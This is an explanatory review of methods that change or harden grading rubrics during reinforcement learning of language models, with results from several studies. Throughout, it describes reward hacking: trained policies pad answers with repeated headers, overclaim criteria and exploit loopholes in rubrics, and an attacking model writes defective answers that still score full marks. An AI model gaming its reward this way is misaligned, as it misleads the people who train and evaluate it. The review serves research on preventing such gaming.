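*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so training can't encourage the first addition or discourage the second.

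ACE-RL fixes its criteria before training. Several teams have since tried changing the rubric as the policy changes, by hiding parts of it or writing new criteria.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, which researchers at Scale AI introduced in August 2026, removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, $w_k$ is its weight and $s_k$ is the judge's pass or fail, the reward is:

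$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection. Otherwise, one report might outscore another only because it faced easier criteria.

Suppose the rubric for a report on flood defences has five criteria of equal weight: clear headings, an opening summary, a list of next steps, the cost of each option, and an explanation of which option is best value. A thin report meets the first three, and an untidy but useful one meets the last two. With 40% dropout, each step removes two criteria:

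| Criteria removed | Thin report | Useful report |
|---|---|---|
| None (full rubric) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Headings and costs | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Costs and best value | 1.00 | 0 |
| Headings and summary | 0.33 | 0.67 |

There are ten ways to remove two of the five criteria. The thin report scores higher in seven of them and the useful one in three. In a group of only these two reports, the higher-scoring report always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, so the thin report's average advantage falls from 1 to 0.4. A report that met all five criteria would beat the thin report in nine cases and tie in the tenth, for an average advantage of 0.9.

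In this example, dropout weakens a narrow lead far more than a broad one, but it doesn't reverse the narrow lead. If most of the criteria reward formatting, better-formatted responses still score higher on average.

*Rubric Dropout* explains the effect in terms of noise. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every rollout's average advantage by the same factor, $1-f$, and gives it a variance of:

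$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Here $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between rollout $i$'s mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. For a lead of a given size, the variance is largest when the whole lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism. GRPO applies the division separately to each selection of criteria, so the average advantages in the example shrink by different amounts.

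### A slower decline from a similar peak

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with about 30 criteria per prompt. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on prompts from other benchmarks, and two judges scored the same answers. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold score. The researchers also measured overclaiming, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude marked as unmet. Claude can be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose.

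Without dropout, the largest model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, when the decline was under way:

| Policy | Medicine, none | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Science, none | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
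| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Overclaiming fell in every setting. In the largest model, the improvement was mostly in content. In science, 50% dropout raised the share of comparison criteria met from 41.9% to 55.9%, while in medicine the share of communication criteria met barely changed.

Dropout raised peak scores only slightly. For the largest model, 50% dropout raised the peak from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. The science policies all declined after their peaks, by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. A designer who knew when to stop training would therefore gain much less from dropout than the table suggests. But ordinary training has no gold score to show when to stop, so dropout is still useful for making late stopping less harmful.

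The evidence for choosing a dropout rate is weak. On the largest medical model, rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% changed the late gold score by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points. The researchers recommend 30% to 50%, but almost all their results come from single runs. In one of the few repeats, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout averaged 23.1%, compared with 26.2% in the run shown above. That is no better than training without dropout.

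Dropout requires no extra judge calls, because the judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway. At dropout rates of 30% and 50%, the reward on the full training rubric never fell by more than 0.6 points. Without dropout, every science answer late in training hit the length limit, and late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The policies trained with dropout wrote more varied text, but the paper doesn't report a comparable figure for its length.

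Dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric express the same requirement. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same behaviour. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two medical runs.

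### Writing new criteria from current responses

Rezaei and colleagues add new criteria at every training step, whereas dropout can only hide existing ones. For each prompt, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from either the original model or the previous version of the policy. They use a language model, o3-mini, to look for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turn them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, they add about eight criteria to the human-written rubric and score the rollouts on the longer list.

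They justify this with a bound on the error in the training update. Let $g_U$ be the gradient under a complete list of criteria, $g_R$ the gradient under the current rubric and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then:

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The maximum possible error shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria falls. This assumes that each new criterion belongs on the complete list, and the formula has no term for incorrect criteria.

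The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval's length correction makes the results look quite different:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed rubric plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| New criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
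| New criteria from comparison with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on the fixed rubric raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. New criteria added as much as 8.6 points to the ordinary win rate and 3.5 to the corrected one. Adding general criteria that never change raised the corrected win rate nearly as much. The new criteria clearly changed what the policy wrote, but much of the gain in the ordinary win rate seems to come from longer answers.

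One of the published samples may help explain this. For a prompt about making a chemical, one new criterion rewards a concise response, while others reward purification steps, ways to monitor each reaction, an economic analysis, an alternative method and advice on scaling up. A policy can meet most of these criteria by writing more.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to research reports. Its 8-billion-parameter policy searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each prompt and writes criteria that stay in the rubric throughout. At each step, GPT-4.1 then reads all the rollouts together with their search results and proposes more criteria. Some reward relevant facts that a rollout has found, and others penalise common faults, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look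 precise. The method discards added criteria that don't separate the rollouts and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

Removing these evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points. The full course of reinforcement learning raised a four-benchmark average from 53.9 to 65.6, so changing the criteria probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. The quality of the initial criteria also mattered. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the model started at an average of 54.7 and reached 56.7 with criteria written after a web search, 55.6 with criteria written without one, and 54.8 with one general rubric for all prompts.

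Keeping the criteria with the widest spread may also be risky. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, a method that gives such criteria more weight. Late in training, POW3R's gold score in medicine was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary reward. The researchers suggest that a criterion may have a wide spread because some rollouts have begun to game it. They ran a simplified version of POW3R only once, and Shao and colleagues select criteria instead of reweighting them, so the comparison is indirect.

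### Replacing only what every response satisfies

Selecting criteria by spread can also remove ones that still matter. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a more cautious rule that replaces a criterion only when all eight responses to a prompt fully satisfy it. A criterion that all eight fail stays, since the policy may not have learned to meet it yet. GPT-5.4 looks for remaining differences between the eight responses and writes up to three replacements. The judge then scores the same responses on the new criteria before the policy update.

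In one case, all eight video scripts contained every element the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its earlier clues. One script kept full marks, but another got zero because it explained its ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events without a cause.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write scripts for animation and live action, and GPT-5.4 scored them on twelve fixed measures. The averages below cover four training runs:

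| Training reward | Script score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| RARE, replacements reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| RARE, replacements penalise observed flaws | 75.80 |

The best version gained 3.82 points over fixed rubrics. Criteria about flaws worked better than criteria about desired qualities, which is consistent with what Mahmoud and colleagues suspect, that rubrics contain too few criteria about flaws. The adapted DR Tulu method's low score is weak evidence about the original, which relies on web searches.

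Five doctoral students also compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three of them rating each pair. A majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13. RARE needed 7.8% more calls to the judge and the criterion writer. Its advantage on ordinary writing was much smaller. On WritingBench, a single run scored 8.34 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for a fixed rubric. None of these scores corrects for length, so longer scripts may explain some of the gain.

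Replacing a criterion that every rollout satisfies removes no training signal at that step, but the policy may later stop meeting it. With a fixed rubric, if the policy began to neglect the criterion, rollouts would again score differently on it, and this would affect training. Once the criterion is replaced, the reward may no longer prevent this decline. Tian and colleagues tested new scripts at the end of training and found that 90.4% still fully met the replaced criteria. The loss was small, but about one script in ten fell short on criteria that every rollout had once satisfied.

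### Looking for loopholes before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tries to find a rubric's weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. A language model writes a response that gets full marks despite a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, for example, the response might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate judging step confirms the defect, the model revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a final review approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted change. The rubric then stays fixed during training.

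On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics agreed with the known preference 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for ChasingTail, the best competing method. The number of criteria barely increased, from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so a longer list doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects instead of writing the bad responses, perhaps because some of the resulting criteria penalised good answers.

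The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics from each method. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those corrected for length or style. With Qwen2.5-7B, ChasingTail had a higher uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval, 40.0% against 39.6%, but RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% after length correction. As in the experiments of Rezaei and colleagues, the correction removed much of the gain over the untrained model, reducing RubricArmor's from 12 points to less than 5.

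This approach avoids the complications of a changing reward, but it protects only against defects that the attacking model finds. For example, a criterion that checks whether the text places Paris in Europe won't catch a wrong population figure. A policy that trains for hundreds of steps may also find tricks that seven rounds of attack missed.

### Reading the reward curve

A rubric that changes during training makes progress harder to measure. Suppose eight scripts average 0.80 on five equally weighted criteria, one of which they all fully satisfy. If RARE replaces that criterion with one on which they average half marks, the mean reward falls to 0.70, although the scripts haven't changed. A later rise to 0.80 could reflect better scripts, but the reward curve would show no net gain.

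Rubric Dropout largely avoids this problem because the judge still marks every criterion, so designers can plot the full score without extra grading. Methods that write new criteria need a separate, fixed test, such as the held-out prompts with human-written rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues used. Shao and colleagues found that the run with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run.

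### Blind spots in the model that writes the criteria

A changing rubric is harder to exploit only if the new criteria are sound, and the carbon dioxide example shows how easily one could be wrong. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a better rubric would reward the claim that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, but sulphur dioxide does too. A criterion based on that claim would have trained the policy to repeat a plausible mistake, and a grader without that knowledge would have marked it correct.

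Using several models or steps doesn't necessarily solve this. In RubricArmor's main experiments, a single model writes the attacks, confirms the defects and repairs the rubric, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in judging defects can pass into the criteria. In RARE, GPT-5.4 writes the new criteria and also scores the final scripts. Claude Sonnet 5 and the human raters preferred the same policy as GPT-5.4, so a shared bias is less likely to explain the whole gain. DR Tulu can draw on sources outside the model, but someone still has to decide which of the retrieved facts deserve marks.

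Researchers at Meta addressed a different blind spot in September 2026, in work on aligning rubrics with expert writing. Before they aligned the rubrics, judges preferred AI-written sections of papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Some of the AI-written sections may have been better. But if the judges just liked a familiar style, a policy trained on their verdicts would move further from expert writing, and new criteria based on the same preferences would speed up that shift. The human evidence consists of only 38 judgements, so the margin of error is up to about 16 percentage points either way.
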